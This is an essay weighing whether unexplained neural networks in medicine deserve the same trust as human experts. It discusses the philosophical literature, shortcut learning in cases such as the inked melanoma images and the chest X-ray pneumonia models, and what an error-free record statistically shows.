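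Skill in one task may also fail to carry over to a related one. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein think such uneven skill is normal among professionals, who find it hard to tell where their own expertise ends.

Networks easily meet the condition about practice, since they can train on more labelled images than a radiologist sees in a career. The condition about cues is harder to check. A commander usually learns from the kinds of fire he will fight, but a network may learn from one hospital's images and then be used in another, where the same cues are useless.

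### The case for equal treatment

Medicine already relies on treatments that nobody can fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for most of a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for over half a century, and how it works is still uncertain. The justification for both is that patients get better.

Treatments based on plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, believing this would stop the cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them, but stopped early because more of these people developed cancer and died than in the comparison group. A hospital that insists on explanations,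 and so chooses a network it understands over a more accurate one, will miss some diseases that the other would have caught.

But a drug trial is more demanding than the tests most networks go through. Researchers assign patients to the drug at random and observe what happens to them, whereas a network may only have had to classify stored images. Regulators also approve a drug for particular conditions. So the medical precedent supports relying on an unexplained network for a specific use, after equally careful testing for that use.

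Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object to holding AI systems to a higher standard of explanation than people. In 2018 a committee of the British House of Lords called it unacceptable to use an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Loan officers don't meet that standard, because they may turn down an unshaven applicant partly for his appearance and sincerely give a different reason. Judges can say how much weight they gave each factor when sentencing someone, but not how they arrived at those weights.

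Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation, but they think it should be the kind that people give each other, which is short and mentions only what mattered most. A car insurer that uses a neural network might tell a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night. She could use that information, but not a list of the network's weights. Zerilli and colleagues would set stricter standards for higher-stakes decisions, whether a person or a machine makes them.

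Their comparison is fair, but it could equally support asking more of loan officers. It also concerns what the person affected by a decision should hear. A hospital deciding whether to buy a network needs to know when the network will fail, and one-sentence reasons may not reveal that.

Experts who can give reasons are not necessarily more accurate. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared the accuracy of experts' judgements, mostly in medicine and psychology, with that of formulas or other mechanical procedures. The mechanical procedures did better in 63 studies, about equally well in 65 and worse in 8.

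### Familiar errors, questions and responsibility

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that people may be no more transparent than machines. But he objects that the hidden part of human thinking is similar from person to person, and that people have long experience of its effects. Networks learn from different data for different purposes, and they change quickly, so they may, for example, discriminate in new ways and give plausible reasons that hide it.

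Human judgement is less uniform than Hill suggests, since radiologists agree poorly with each other about their first impressions of mammograms. But hospitals know some of the common causes of human error, such as tiredness, and they can have a second person check the result. If two radiologists each miss 10% of tumours and their errors are independent, together they will miss only 1%. In practice they will miss more, because some tumours are hard for anyone to see. A second copy of the same network, however, would miss the same tumours as the first. Hill's objection also weakens as people gain experience with a particular network, and he accepts that a single, slowly changing kind of AI that people had observed for a long time might deserve the same treatment as people.

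Another difference is that people can answer questions, and their answers affect what they do next. Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most didn't notice the switch and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. When they chose between the same two faces again, they tended to pick the one they had defended. Their reasons helped to predict this second choice even though they were false as an account of the first.

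Social pressure has a similar effect. If a recruiter says she rejected someone for lack of experience and then hires someone with less, her colleagues may complain, so she has an incentive to be consistent. Her stated reason is therefore a kind of commitment, though people don't always keep their commitments. By contrast, the programs that researchers commonly use to explain a network's decisions are separate from the network, and their explanations don't affect what it does next.

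People can also lose their jobs or pay fines for their mistakes. Zerilli and colleagues reply that such penalties exist because people, unlike machines, have motives that can lead them astray. The network does lack such motives, but penalties also give someone a reason to look for errors and keep records, as the hatcheries did when they deducted money for each wrongly sorted chick. The manufacturer or the hospital can take on this responsibility for a network, so the need for accountability doesn't rule out using one that nobody can explain.

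In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) defend a double standard because engineers can examine and change a machine's design far more easily than a person's brain. Their example is the 2018 crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor misreported the aircraft's angle, and an automatic system pushed the nose down. It is correct to say that the system "believed" the nose was too high, but to prevent another crash, engineers had to know that its design relied on a single sensor. The example shows the value of knowing a machine's design, but it is weaker evidence about unexplained skills, because engineers had designed this system and could state the rule it followed.

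Günther and Kasirzadeh's other argument is closer to the case of unlabelled features. They imagine a network that recognises dogs partly by computing

$$x_1^7\cdot\frac{1}{x_2^3}\cdot x_4\cdot\sqrt[3]{x_5},$$

where each $x$ is the colour value of one pixel. The formula is exact, but nobody can translate it into an ordinary reason such as "it has four legs". The short explanations that Zerilli and colleagues recommend may then be unavailable, or only approximately true. Engineers can still study the network's design, so Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that they should.

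### Networks that learned the wrong cue

A network can score well by using a cue that has little to do with the disease. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) defines shortcut learning as reliance on a convenient cue that doesn't reflect the intended medical relationship, so that the network fails when the cue is removed or reversed, or when the network is used elsewhere.

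Doctors often mark suspicious moles with ink before removing them, so ink may be more common in photographs of skin cancer. In 2019 Julia Winkler and colleagues tested a commercially available network on images of 23 melanomas and 107 harmless moles, with and without ink.

| Images | Melanomas detected | Harmless moles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 of 23 | 17 of 107 |
| With ink | 23 of 23 | 58 of 107 |
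| With ink, cropped to remove it | 23 of 23 | 3 of 107 |

The ink more than tripled the number of false alarms. Someone who checked only the melanomas would have seen a perfect score. The cropped images produced fewer false alarms than the images that never had ink, so the surrounding skin may have caused some false alarms too.

In 2018, John Zech and colleagues found a similar problem with chest X-rays. They trained a network on images from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health to detect pneumonia. Its area under the curve, where guessing would give 0.5, fell from 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions to 0.815 on images from a third.

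About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the other institution, and a network could identify the source of an image more than 99.9% of the time. Ignoring the lungs and ranking every Mount Sinai image above all the others would have scored 0.861, so the network's score of 0.931 was much less impressive than it looked.

The lower score at the third institution could partly reflect differences between the patients. But Zech and colleagues also varied how common pneumonia was in the training images. When it was ten times as common at one institution as at the other, the network did better on new images from those two places but not on images from the third. This is good evidence that the network was using the source of the image to predict pneumonia.

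Recent research suggests that the problem persists. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) describes growing evidence that medical networks sometimes use shortcuts, and *Beyond Classification* (2026) still calls shortcut learning a critical failure mode, though neither statement shows how common shortcuts are. Some shortcuts are also invisible to people. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites work in which networks could predict patients' race from several kinds of medical image, although human experts saw no sign of it.

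*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* warns that a network may contain information about a shortcut without using it. It describes Zhang's experiment with UNI, a network for analysing images of tissue. When Zhang adjusted UNI's features to hide which hospital an image came from, the area under the curve for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the figure for detecting disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. Detecting the disease evidently required little of the information that identified the hospital. But removing such information isn't always safe, because images from a hospital that treats the most serious cases may look different for medical reasons.

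### What a thousand correct cases show

Suppose a network has classified 1,000 cases without an error. If its true error rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the probability of such a record is $(1-p)^{1000}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that the record leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^{1000}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/1000}\approx 0.003.$$

A record of 1,000 cases without an error supports an error rate below about 0.3%. A single error would raise that limit to about 0.47%. For large numbers of cases with no errors, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so showing that a network makes fewer than one error in a million would take about 3 million error-free cases.

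However, the cases have to be independent. If the 1,000 images are ten nearly identical ones from each of 100 patients, they provide little more evidence than 100 cases, and the limit rises to about 3%.

A network chosen for its record may also just have been lucky. Suppose a hospital tests 20 networks on separate sets of 1,000 cases, and each network has a true error rate of 0.3%. The chance that at least one makes no errors is about 64%. Kahneman and Klein make a similar point about the financial industry, where people who succeed by chance can come to believe they have a skill.

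The calculation also applies only to cases drawn from the same source as the test cases. Suppose none of the 1,000 test cases was a mole marked with ink, and the network misclassifies half of all marked moles. In a clinic where 20% of moles are marked, the network will be wrong at least 10% of the time, more than 30 times the limit of 0.3%. Testing more unmarked moles would lower the calculated limit without revealing the problem.

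An expert's record can be misleading when the expert's own tests or treatments affect the outcome. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and the infections he spread this way must have made his hunches seem remarkably accurate.

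In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than others. The records did show this pattern, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their risk of dying. A hospital that used the predictions to decide who needed less care could have killed some of these patients. Records of more patients from the same hospital would have confirmed the prediction, because those with asthma would have received the same intensive care.

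### What an explanation adds

An explanation can show which cases to test next. If 1% of a clinic's moles have ink on them, a random sample of 1,000 will include only about ten marked moles. Even if the network gets all ten right, its error rate on marked moles could still be as high as 26%. Someone who suspects that ink matters can test the network on 300 marked moles instead. If it makes no errors on those, the upper limit on its error rate for marked moles falls to about 1%.

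Explanations can also help people notice when an old record no longer applies. A hospital that knows its network relies on fine texture should test the network again after buying a scanner that smooths images. Without that knowledge, it might not realise that the new scanner matters. Similarly, once researchers knew that chick sexers look for a bulge, they could see why a misleading camera angle had fooled all five professionals.

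These explanations are all partial. People can discover that ink affects a network's answers, and crop the ink out, without describing everything the network does. A partial explanation is most useful when someone has an idea of what might go wrong, and less useful against a problem nobody has thought of, such as an unwanted trait that a network learned from another network's outputs.

An explanation can also be wrong. Suppose a network that predicts which prisoners will reoffend relies on ethnicity, which is correlated with age in the records. A program that explains the network's decisions might cite age instead, and its explanation would match many of the predictions. To find the mistake, researchers would have to change only the prisoner's age in the input and see whether the prediction changed.

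Even when people can explain a skill correctly, they have to count mistakes to find out how often it fails. A hatchery that knows a chick sexer looks for a bulge still can't tell from that whether she is right 95% or 99% of the time.
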